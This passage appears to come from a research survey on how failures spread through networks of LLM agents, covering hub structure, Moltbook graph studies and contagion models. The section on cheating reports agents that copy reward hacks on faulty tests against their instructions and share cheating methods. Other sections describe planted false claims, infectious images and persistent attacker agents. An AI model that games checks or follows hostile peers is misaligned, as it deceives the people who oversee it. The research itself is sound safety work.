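*Beyond Preset Identities* (2026) gives a worked example from a simulated café with ten agents. The café's log had 791 chat entries. Dropping one empty entry and the 155 that involved the researcher left 635 messages. Each message added one to the weight of the link from its sender to its named addressee.

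Messages in group chats often name no addressee. For such logs, *Illusion* (2026) provides a prompt for a language model to estimate how likely agent j is to have used agent i's output. Strong evidence includes j citing i's work or running code that only i produced. Similar wording is weaker evidence, and generic text that j could have written alone provides little. Similarity is especially unreliable when both agents run on the same model, because they may write the same thing without any contact. An outsider who obtains the logs can also use this method, so keeping the organisation chart secret may not prevent them from finding the hubs.

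*GraphTracer* (2025) traces failures through graphs that show which agents cite and build on whose information. These graphs come closer to measuring authority than message counts do, but they would also need to show whether the recipient checked the information before using it.

An auditor may not need a graph to find a particular problem. In a test on 100 recorded runs, *EAIR*'s AI auditor found the planted problems whether it had a labelled graph, an unlabelled graph or no graph. An operator still needs a graph to calculate betweenness or a percolation threshold.

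### The common layouts

*InconLens* (2026) lists four common designs: centralised, hierarchical, decentralised, and built around a shared pool of messages. It describes the centralised design, with one orchestrator and its workers, as among the most widely used. The orchestrator also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop, which adds to its authority.

In a pipeline, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. *MetaboT* (2025), a system for querying a database about the chemistry of living things, passes each user question from an entry agent to a validator and then to a supervisor. The supervisor either calls another agent or goes straight to writing the database query, so the pipeline branches at that point.

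In a group discussion, every agent can read what every other agent writes. Teams of six show how much the hubs depend on the layout:

| Layout | Highest degree | Highest betweenness | Greatest authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator, five workers | The orchestrator, 5 | The orchestrator, 100% | The orchestrator, if workers do not check |
| Pipeline | The four middle agents, 2 | The third and fourth agents, 60% | The first agent, if later ones do not check |
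| Group discussion | All six, 5 | None, 0% | Whichever agents the others believe |

The first agent in the pipeline has only one link, and no traffic between other agents passes through it, yet its mistakes can reach all five agents after it. In the group discussion, every agent has the same degree and betweenness, so only authority can make one a hub. Reid and colleagues warn that such groups are prone to groupthink. If that happens, a majority may have more authority than any one member.

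Open populations of agents have no fixed network plan. Reid and colleagues describe companies in which the personnel, finance and IT departments each run a long-lived agent. These agents start without knowing the whole network and have to find one another. Moltbook is a much larger example, and several research groups have measured its structure.

### The hubs of Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in separate communities. Holtz (2026) studied its first three and a half days in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied its first week in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, and Price and colleagues studied its first twelve days.

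| Study | Agents | One-way links | Links that were returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 22,021 | 209,504 | 12.9% |
| Price and colleagues | 14,067 | 109,032 | 1.0% |

The differences partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. Price and colleagues' dataset left out replies to comments and included at most 100 comments per post, so it missed many links, especially to the most popular agents. Few links were returned in any of the three samples, which suggests that agents mostly broadcast rather than converse.

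In every sample, a few agents have far more links than the rest. In the network Li and colleagues studied, the median agent had five links, incoming and outgoing combined, while the best-connected had 16,879, or about 8% of all links. Sodano and colleagues found that the median user had received comments from six others and the most popular from 1,031. A densely connected core contained only 343 users, or 0.9% of users, each linked to at least 102 others in the core.

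The distribution of connections in these networks does not follow a clean power law. Sodano and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 1.5 but concluded that the network is not strictly scale-free. *MoltGraph* (2026), which followed 11,874 agents over 30 days, reports exponents from 1.95 to 2.83, with a very poor fit. It also reports that the top 1% of agents held about 46% of all betweenness in its agent-to-agent network.

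Moltbook's traffic hubs are mainly its most active commenters. In Li and colleagues' data, an agent's betweenness correlated at 0.88 with the number of agents it commented on, but only at 0.41 with the number that commented on it. Price and colleagues used an algorithm that scores agents separately as "hubs", which actively comment, and "authorities", which attract comments. No agent ranked in the top 20 on both scores. Neither score shows whether an agent acted on what it read.

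Sodano and colleagues removed users from their network and measured how much of the original giant component remained, ignoring the direction of links.

| Users removed | At random | Most commented-on first | Most active commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing users at random cut off few others, while removing the 1% who had commented on the most other users cut off about a quarter of the network. Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in power-law networks. Moltbook would not necessarily stop working after such a removal, because agents communicate through the platform, which the comment graph leaves out, and a user cut off in the graph can still read and post.

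The mass commenters may also matter less than their betweenness implies. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others. An agent that posts the same advertisement thousands of times may pass along little information, even though shortest paths in the graph run through it.

Votes are a better but still indirect sign of authority. Price and colleagues found that 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Agents that offer a service may have a more practical kind of authority. Li and colleagues ranked MoltReg, which gives other agents a common way to use tools, as the second most influential agent.

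The first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter. This fits preferential attachment, but Price and colleagues caution that early agents had more time to collect votes and that the platform may have promoted them.

All of these samples cover only part of Moltbook. The platform had over 1.4 million posts within three weeks, according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), while Price and colleagues sampled 20,040 and Sodano and colleagues 235,572. Moltbook also had weak checks on whether an account belonged to an agent, so some apparent hubs may have been people or simple scripts.

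### Where the theory of large networks applies

A team of six agents is even further from the large networks of percolation theory than the team of 25. An operator also doesn't need an approximation for a team this small, because each agent is either working or stopped and the operator can test all 64 combinations.

Populations of thousands of agents are large enough for thresholds to be meaningful. Passaro and colleagues simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, and the Moltbook samples fall within that range. However, the formula for random loss fails for a strict hierarchy even with thousands of agents.

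The assumption of random wiring is partly right for Moltbook. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared the platform with randomly wired networks and found that their giant components were close in size. Degrees therefore seem to explain most of Moltbook's overall connectivity, but they do not explain its local structure. Li and colleagues found that an agent's neighbours were far more likely to be linked to each other than in a random network of the same size, so a search would soon return to nodes it had already visited.

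A single extreme hub can also dominate the average used to calculate κ, as in the star that Joos and colleagues described. In the network of Li and colleagues, the best-connected agent alone raises κ to about 680, which gives a predicted critical loss above 99.8%. The removal test by Sodano and colleagues stopped at 20%, so it cannot show whether a threshold that high is realistic.

### Links that agents create while running

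Many systems have no fixed graph to analyse. In *AgentConductor* (2026), an orchestrator for programming tasks writes a new plan of interactions each turn, using the errors and logs from the previous turn to choose which agents to reuse, rerun or activate. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) generates a new graph for every query by scoring each permitted link. Because the set of nodes can also change, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats events, such as messages or tool calls, as the nodes of a graph that grows while the agents work.

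Agents in a group with fixed membership can also change whom they talk to. In the simulated café, 24 of the 45 possible pairs exchanged messages in the first phase, 20 in the second and 33 in the third. A single graph of the whole period would not show these changes.

Even one new link can matter in a small team. If two workers under different supervisors in the 25-agent hierarchy start to message each other directly, the orchestrator's betweenness falls only from 78% to 74%, but removing the orchestrator now leaves 96 pairs of agents connected instead of 60. The link also lets a false claim cross between branches without passing through a supervisor or the orchestrator, and an operator who relies on the organisation chart will not see the link.

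Rewiring can reconnect agents after a failure, but it can also create a new hub. If a supervisor stops and the orchestrator gives its five workers to another supervisor, all 276 pairs of remaining agents are connected, compared with 171 without the repair. The second supervisor now has 11 links. If it also stops and the orchestrator doesn't reassign its ten workers, only 78 pairs stay connected, the same number as without the first repair.

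The order of events also limits what can spread. If B writes to C before hearing from A, nothing from A can reach C through that message, even though a graph of the whole day's messages would show a path from A to C. This matters on Moltbook, where Price and colleagues found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last recorded action. Many agents that appear connected were never active at the same time. Later agents could read posts by agents that had left, but could not get a response from them.

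How long links last can change the outcome even when every agent keeps the same number of links. Passaro and colleagues compared fixed networks with networks whose links they reshuffled before every interaction. For one pair of words, agents on sparse fixed networks reached an agreement that they could not reach when every agent could meet every other. This agreement depended on meeting the same neighbours repeatedly, so the agents' degrees alone would not have predicted it.

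## How AI agents respond when their neighbours fail or misbehave

How far a failure spreads depends on how each agent responds to it, as well as on which agents are linked. Every cascade model assumes a rule for this response. In Watts's model, for example, an agent fails once a fixed fraction of its neighbours have failed. Researchers can rarely measure such a rule in people, because they cannot put the same person in the same situation hundreds of times. In 2026, several groups ran such repeated tests on language models.

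### How often an agent copies its contacts

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to repost one of four political statements: migration must be limited, migration must be stopped, the police should be defunded, and everybody should have the right to own a gun. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent received a prompt containing the post, the number of its contacts who supported the post, and an instruction to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. The agent answered yes or no.

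Before predicting any cascade, they measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent reposts when m of its k contacts have done so. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, using 147 values of k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

If agents followed a fixed fraction, f would depend only on m/k. In fact, an agent reposted at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The more contacts an agent has, the smaller the fraction it takes to give it an even chance of reposting:

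| Contacts | Fraction needed for an even chance | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

These agents do not wait for a fixed fraction or a fixed number of their contacts to repost. With a fixed threshold of 30%, an agent with 152 contacts would repost only after 46 of them had. Hubs are therefore weaker barriers to a cascade here than in Watts's model.

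A statement's content matters most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had reposted, the agent reposted the statement on guns 82% of the time and each of the other statements at most 23% of the time.

### From single decisions to a tipping point

In the simulated cascades, a random group of agents reposts at the start. Every other agent decides again each time another of its contacts reposts, and it cannot take a repost back. The probability that an agent has reposted by the time m contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

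F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) · (1 − f(2, k)) · … · (1 − f(m, k)).

Suppose an agent's chance of reposting is 10% when one contact has reposted, 20% when two have and 40% when three have. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%, so the chance that it has reposted by then is 57%.

The result is the same as if each agent had drawn a hidden threshold at the start and reposted once that many of its contacts had. In the example, the threshold is one contact for 10% of agents, two for 18% and three for 29%, while the other 43% need more or never repost. Repeated chances to repost turn a random response into a threshold contagion, whose outcome existing theory can predict.

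Baumann and Starnini used the theory of Gleeson and Cahalane. Let ρ be the fraction of agents that repost at the start and q the probability that a link leads to an agent that has reposted. Then

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) · Σ (k·p_k/⟨k⟩) · A(k, q),

where A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of an agent's other k − 1 contacts has reposted with probability q. The cascade stops at the smallest q that satisfies the equation. As ρ increases, this solution usually rises slowly until, at the tipping point, it disappears. The next solution is much higher, so the cascade suddenly reaches most of the network. In the sparsest networks, three of the four posts had no such jump and spread gradually further as ρ increased.

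The theory gives these values for the fraction of agents that must repost at the start for a post to reach half of the network:

| Post | Random network, average degree 2 | Random network, average degree 5 | Power-law network, average degree about 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Stop migration | Over 30% | 21% | 13% |
| Defund the police | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| Right to own a gun | 2% | 6% | 4% |

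They then ran the cascades, querying the model for every decision. The results closely matched the predictions, except that the posts on defunding the police and limiting migration spread slightly earlier. Some agreement was to be expected, because an agent with no memory can respond only to what is in its prompt. The test shows that the theory works for networks of 1,000 such agents, but agents with a history may be less predictable.

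### The cost of ignoring the number of contacts

Baumann and Starnini tried applying a single response to every agent, which would take much less work to measure, but it underestimated the seed needed to tip their power-law network. It predicted that 1% or less would be enough, when the true figure is between 4% and 13%. They had calculated this response by averaging the measured responses over all the degrees in the network. Although 71% of agents have three to five contacts, agents with ten or more have so many different degrees that they make up 94% of the average, so it resembles a hub's response.

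Giving common degrees more weight reduced the average error in the predicted cascade size from 14 percentage points to 8 or 9. A response measured in one large group, where every agent sees 155 others, did worse. When the researchers applied it by the fraction of contacts, every network tipped at the smallest seed they tested, 0.5%, and when they applied it by the number of contacts, the post hardly spread.

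Knowing the network is not enough to correct this error, because its direction depends on the post. In the sparsest network, averaging made the post on guns look less contagious than it was and the other three look more contagious. The problem would also arise in a small team such as the 25-agent hierarchy, where testing workers, which have one neighbour each, would give little information about how a supervisor with six neighbours responds.

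The falling threshold may not hold for other agents or decisions. The experiment used one weak model, one prompt and four posts, and the agents saw only how many contacts had reposted, not who they were or what they had said. Reposting an opinion also differs from accepting a false result at work. Baumann and Starnini point out that the evidence on people is mixed. Skype users' thresholds did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had, while well-connected Twitter users were less likely to share any given message.

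### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how agents respond to a more serious kind of misbehaviour. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

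The number of accepted cheats in view made less difference than whether there were any:

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example of cheating is enough for most agents, which resembles simple contagion, but later examples had less effect than the first. GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate rose from 17% with no examples to 58% after one and 68% after three. If each exposure had acted independently, the rate after three would have been 89%. Perhaps the first example had already supplied a working method and shown that the system would accept it.

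Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

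Cheating spread somewhat further in randomly wired networks (34%) than in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other (26%). Such clusters should help a threshold contagion spread, because several of an agent's neighbours can fail together. The difference therefore suggests simple contagion, in which one cheating neighbour can be enough, but the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference.

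Agents also responded to what others said about a cheat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated if they received no warning, 12 if they received one and 2 if they received two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. A model that counts only failed neighbours omits the influence of neighbours that object.

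In a similar case without a planted cheater, fraudulent mathematical proofs spread through a research system's library, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The system automatically added every accepted proof to the library.

Models differ greatly in how readily they copy other agents' cheating. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents code from a model that had learned to cheat in training. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied the most common cheat in 52% to 85% of cases, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so in under 1%. An operator who changes models therefore has to measure again how the agents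 respond to cheating.

### Transmission along chains and in full groups

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of rapid spread. It simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs. A single manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to make almost all of them behave harmfully, and the number of infected agents grew exponentially.

In a chain, a failure reaches the last agent only if every agent before it passes it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that persuade agents to pass them on. If an agent passes on an idea with probability p at each meeting, the idea spreads when agents meet more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is 20%. In teams of six, ideas spread much less when the first infected agent could contact only one teammate than when it could contact all five. In longer chains, some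 ideas kept spreading but lost their original message. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

Hu and colleagues worked out when cheating grows along a chain of coding agents. Each agent sees k examples from the previous agent, all of which passed the tests. Let θ be the probability that it cheats when exactly one example does, and u the probability that it passes the tests when none does. While cheating is rare, each step multiplies the fraction of examples that cheat by

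R = k·θ/u.

With five examples and θ = 10%, R is 2 if the agent solves a quarter of the tasks honestly and about 0.6 if it solves 80% honestly. An agent that is equally willing to cheat on all tasks can therefore spread cheating on hard tasks but not on easy ones, where honest solutions displace the cheats. In the experiments, honest solutions made cheating less common over the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheat grew more common as the justifications in the code became more persuasive.

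Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, compared a chain with a full group, using three agents that judged each other's answers. Each agent chose among five ways of answering, such as working step by step, and used a method more often after it won a comparison. Liu measured the influence of agent j on agent i as

γ = |w_after − w_before| / |w_before|,

where w lists how often agent i uses each method before and after 20 rounds of judging by j. The average values for pairs of agents ran from 0.14 to 0.30. Multiplying the values along a three-step chain gave 0.0126, which Liu interprets as suppression. For the full group, the table of influences had a spectral radius of 1.391, which Liu interprets as a cascade because it is above 1.

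These numbers are poor evidence that a full group amplifies a preference that a chain suppresses. Liu's table gives every agent an influence of 1 on itself, so the radius exceeds 1 whenever all the agents influence one another. In the growth condition for simple contagion, a self-influence of 1 means that agents never recover. Judges that flipped a coin produced a radius of about 1.19 and values of γ that did not differ significantly from those of real judges. In the full group, the variety of methods, measured by entropy, fell by only 0.9% to 1.6%.

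Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, instead followed a single false claim, which an agent can receive, adopt, pass on and later correct. If all agents are alike, the claim can take off when

R = q·τ·λ

is above 1. Here q is the probability that an agent adopts a claim it receives, τ is the average number of times an agent sends the claim over each link before correcting it, and λ is the spectral radius.

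Links also help agents by letting them compare answers. Suppose each agent is independently right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote among itself and its neighbours. For the vote to be right 90% of the time, each agent needs 16 neighbours, which makes the radius at least 16. With τ = 0.12, R is then at least 0.64 if agents adopt a third of false claims, so a network can be both accurate and safe. If they adopt two thirds, R is at least 1.28, which is too high for any network this accurate to be safe.

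Niu and colleagues tested the effect of links on six agents running Grok 4.3, with a false claim planted at one of them:

| Layout | Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled by the first agent, average | Other agents misled in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| Full group | 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

In every layout, one third of the first agent's neighbours adopted the false claim. More agents adopted it in layouts with more links only because more agents heard it. But the prompts gave each source a reliability score, and the agents followed the scores exactly in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had private information that scored lower than the false claim, so the design fixed the adoption rate at a third, and the experiment tests whether agents can apply a stated rule rather than how gullible they are.

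Extra links also stop affecting the growth condition if each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours. R then equals q times that number in any layout where every agent can send to at least one other. A fully linked team of 25 therefore has the same R as the 25-agent hierarchy, whereas under a fixed rate per link its R is eight times as large, because the radii are 24 and 3.

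### When each kind of contagion applies

Simple contagion is the better model when one contact can give an agent something it lacks, such as a working method or a figure it cannot check. The cheating Vaid describes comes close to this. In such cases the growth condition is a reasonable guide to whether a small outbreak will grow, but assuming that exposures are independent overstates the effect of seeing the same failure several times.

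A threshold rule suits agents that know little beyond how many others have done something, as in Baumann and Starnini's networks. The same agent can follow different rules for different content. When one of its two contacts had reposted, it almost always reposted a statement on guns, but it reposted a call to stop migration only 4% of the time. An operator can test which rule an agent follows by showing it zero, one, two and three failed neighbours and checking whether the first or a later one changes its behaviour most. The test has to cover each relevant model, type of task and number of neighbours.

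Neither rule fits agents that judge the source or the content instead of counting neighbours. The Grok agents used reliability scores, and Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that the test was faulty.

Failures can also have a common cause, in which case contagion is the wrong model. In one of Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. A follow-up traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The cause can be harder to identify in real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared ways to cheat on a message board they had improvised. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced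 each other.

Fixing the original fault can help distinguish failures that share a cause from a fault that has spread. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, explains that if several code changes fail only because they all depend on one faulty file, fixing that file fixes them all. But if an agent has built the fault into its own code, the fault survives the repair and can spread further.

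Russo examined 33,105 code changes written by agents and linked those that were open at the same time and touched the same file. In thirteen software projects, which contained 42.5% of the changes, a fault would keep spreading if it crossed 5% of these links. The records do not show how often faults cross, and the rate may change because agents adapt to the test results and messages they receive.

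## One corrupted member in hierarchical, chain and flat teams

Experiments since 2024 seem to disagree about how much of a team's work goes wrong when one member produces wrong or hostile output. Some rank hierarchies as the most resilient layout, while others find that a team built around a hub is the easiest to mislead. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which member the researchers corrupted and whether the other agents checked its output or only passed it on.

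### A faulty worker

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested six existing systems of two to five agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They sorted the systems into three structures. In a linear system, work passes one way from agent to agent. In a flat system, all messages run both ways. A hierarchical system adds a higher-level agent that judges or directs the others.

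The researchers corrupted one agent at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two texts was better.

| Structure | Systems and number of agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gave the final answer | Average drop in performance |
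|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | A debater; a solver | A judge; a critic | 5.5% |
| Flat | Camel (2), SPP (2–5) | An assistant; a programmer | The assistant's user; another assistant | 10.5% |
| Linear | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | A coder in both | A tester in both | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same question and can notice when one is wrong. In MAD, for example, two debaters argue over one question and a judge decides. The 25-agent hierarchy lacks this protection if every worker has a different subtask, because a supervisor has no second answer to compare.

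The six systems also differ in more than layout. They have different roles and instructions, and Camel has only two agents, so no majority can outvote the faulty one. One of the linear systems and one of the flat systems did only programming, where errors did the most harm (an average drop of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation). This may exaggerate the hierarchy's advantage.

In all of these runs, the faulty agent was a worker. In a smaller test, the researchers corrupted agents that hand out work, and this did more harm. Camel's programming score was 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty task-giver. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Neither system is hierarchical, and the researchers did not corrupt the judge in MAD, so the 5.5% figure does not measure the effect of a corrupted leader in a hierarchy.

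Some errors improved the result, by up to 12.1% for MAD on judging texts. In one programming example, an agent noticed a planted error and asked for a correction, and the coder also fixed an older bug while correcting it. Semantic errors did more damage than syntax errors, which language models spot easily.

The order of the agents was not the main weakness of the linear systems. Self-collaboration, one of these systems, normally solved 76.2% of the programming problems, but only 43.3% with a faulty coder. When the researchers told every agent that it could challenge the work it received, the score rose to 70.7%, with the same agents in the same order. Adding an inspector that read and corrected every message raised it to 75.0%.

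### A persistent attacker in five layouts

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite ranking in *NetSafe*. Their teams had six agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Over ten rounds, the agents answered the same question, read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. One agent kept arguing for a wrong answer. The table gives the accuracy of the other five in the first and last rounds.

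| Layout | True-or-false facts | Common-sense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93% → 84% | 65% → 65% | 87% → 84% |
| Ring | 94% → 78% | 64% → 61% | 87% → 84% |
| Tree | 94% → 75% | 63% → 57% | 88% → 83% |
| Star | 95% → 67% | 64% → 54% | 87% → 85% |
| Everyone linked | 94% → 80% | 64% → 58% | 87% → 86% |

The fully connected team ended with higher accuracy than the star and the tree on all three sets of questions, although Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected teams are more vulnerable to misinformation.

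The attacker's position explains the ranking better. The centrality scores Yu and colleagues report for the attacker match the hub of the star, the root of the tree and one end of the chain, so the attacker had the most influential position in the star and the least influential in the chain. The star also had extra links, since its scores match a hub whose five outer agents form a ring. The experiment does not show how a chain compares with a star when the attacker has an equally good position in both.

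The damage also depended on what the attacker argued for. Accuracy on maths fell by at most 4.6 percentage points, compared with 28 for facts in the star. This is probably because an agent can redo a calculation but cannot easily check a fact it is unsure of. When the attacker defended social stereotypes, the honest agents still recognised at least 99.8% of them in the last round in every layout. When all the agents were linked, the honest ones also influenced the attacker, whose accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8%.

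### The same error at the hub and at a worker

*From Spark to Fire* isolated the effect of position by keeping the team fixed and moving the error. It tested two star-shaped teams of four agents, built with the software frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph. The experiment put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of either the central agent or a worker, and measured how much of the team adopted it.

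| Framework | Error starts at the centre | Error starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.29 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.31 |

The growth equations for simple contagion predict a much smaller difference. In a star with three workers, an error at the centre should have √3, or about 1.7, times the effect of an error at a worker. Those equations assume errors pass as easily from worker to centre as from centre to worker. The measured ratios suggest that workers accepted what the centre sent them, while the centre rejected or left out most of what a worker sent it. The researchers did not measure the two directions separately, so this explanation is an inference.

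Layout made little difference when the error started with the agent that begins the work. The researchers tested six frameworks with three or four agents each, made up of two chains, two stars and two groups with a shared conversation. The error reached every agent in five frameworks and 89% of agents in the sixth, a chain. Reviewers in the teams did not reliably stop it.

Two teams with the same layout can also differ greatly. In a later test of CrewAI and LangGraph, which are both stars, outside attackers disguised a false claim as a normal part of the work. The claim reached the final result in 32% to 52% of runs with CrewAI, depending on the task and the disguise, and in 98% to 100% with LangGraph. Details such as how the centre selects and forwards messages must therefore matter as well.

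### Fitting the contagion model to real teams

*From Spark to Fire* also offers a direct test of the simple-contagion model. The researchers gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 runs per layout. They then looked for the values of β and δ that best reproduced the average curve. In their version of the model, the probability p_i that agent i has adopted the error changes as follows:

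p_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)·p_i(t) + (1 − p_i(t))·[1 − Π (1 − β·p_j(t))], multiplied over all agents j whose messages agent i reads.

The product is the chance that none of these agents passes on the error. When all the probabilities are small, the rule reduces to the linear equation behind the growth condition, under which an error grows if βλ is greater than δ. The spectral radius λ in this table follows from each layout:

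| Layout | β | δ | λ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Everyone linked | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The curves fit well, but the growth condition is almost uninformative for these teams. If agents almost never make corrections, any network with a loop meets the condition. In the star, any β above zero is enough. When every agent is linked to every other, βλ is 1.48, or 59 times δ.

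The condition also fails for the chain, but here it underestimates the spread. The chain's spectral radius is 0, as in a hierarchy whose messages run only downwards, so the condition predicts no growth. The codeword nevertheless reached 92% of the agents.

The condition did no better on records of the disguised attacks. For CrewAI, the fitted values were β = 0.22 and δ = 0.02, which put the team at 19 times the threshold, but the false claim reached the final result in only 42% of runs. *From Spark to Fire* describes the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated measure of risk.

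The design of the codeword test partly explains why δ came out near zero. The codeword was not false, so agents had no reason to correct it. Five rounds also left little time for corrections, since an agent with a 2% chance of recovering in each round has a 90% chance of not recovering in any of the five. Once all five agents had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted them as infected for the rest of the run, so any later corrections were not recorded.

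The fitted β ranges from 0.92 in the chain, where each agent reads one other, to 0.37 when each agent reads four. An agent seems to give each source less weight when it has more of them, so an operator who measures β in one layout cannot assume the same value when making predictions about another.

### Agents that keep part of their own opinion

Contagion models treat an agent as either misled or not, but an agent in a discussion may change its mind only partly. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* describes such discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for groups of people. Agent i's belief b_i is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In each round it becomes

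b_i(t + 1) = γ_i·s_i + (1 − γ_i)·[α_i·b_i(t) + (1 − α_i)·Σ w_ij·b_j(t)], summed over the neighbours j of agent i.

Here s_i is the agent's initial belief and γ_i, its stubbornness, is the weight it keeps on that belief. The rest goes to its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs, in the proportions α_i and 1 − α_i. The weights w_ij, which add up to 1, divide the neighbours' share among them.

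Suppose γ is 1/3 and α is 1/2 for every honest agent, so that its initial belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs each count for a third. The honest agents start with 0% belief in a wrong answer, and the attacker's belief in it is fixed at 100%. If the attacker is the hub of a star, it is the honest agents' only neighbour. Their belief in the wrong answer rises to 33% after one round, 44% after two and 48% after three, and settles at 50%.

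In a fully connected team of six, an honest agent that divides its attention equally gives the attacker only a fifth of it. The four other honest agents pull its belief back, and that belief settles at 17%. If the attacker is an outer agent of a star, its influence has to pass through an honest hub. The hub's belief settles at 12.5% and those of the other outer agents at about 6%.

An attacker in the outer position has little influence only because the honest agents hold on to their initial beliefs. If they don't (γ = 0), a single attacker that never changes its belief can be in any position and will eventually persuade every agent connected to it, directly or through others. The layout then affects only how long this takes.

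The researchers tested these predictions with teams of six agents, using six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool to use, for ten rounds each. The attacker defended a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers considered only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, and counted how many of those agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

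| Attacker's position | Average belief in the wrong answer, worked example | Honest agents who switched, experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 50% | 65% |
| Any agent, everyone linked | 17% | 33% |
| Outer agent of a star | 7.5% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so only their order is comparable. That order held across the models. The equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs when the researchers fitted it to recorded discussions, and 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds when they fitted it to only the first part of each discussion. Each fit needs data from the discussion it describes, so these results show that the equation describes how opinions move but not that it can predict how an attack would affect a new team.

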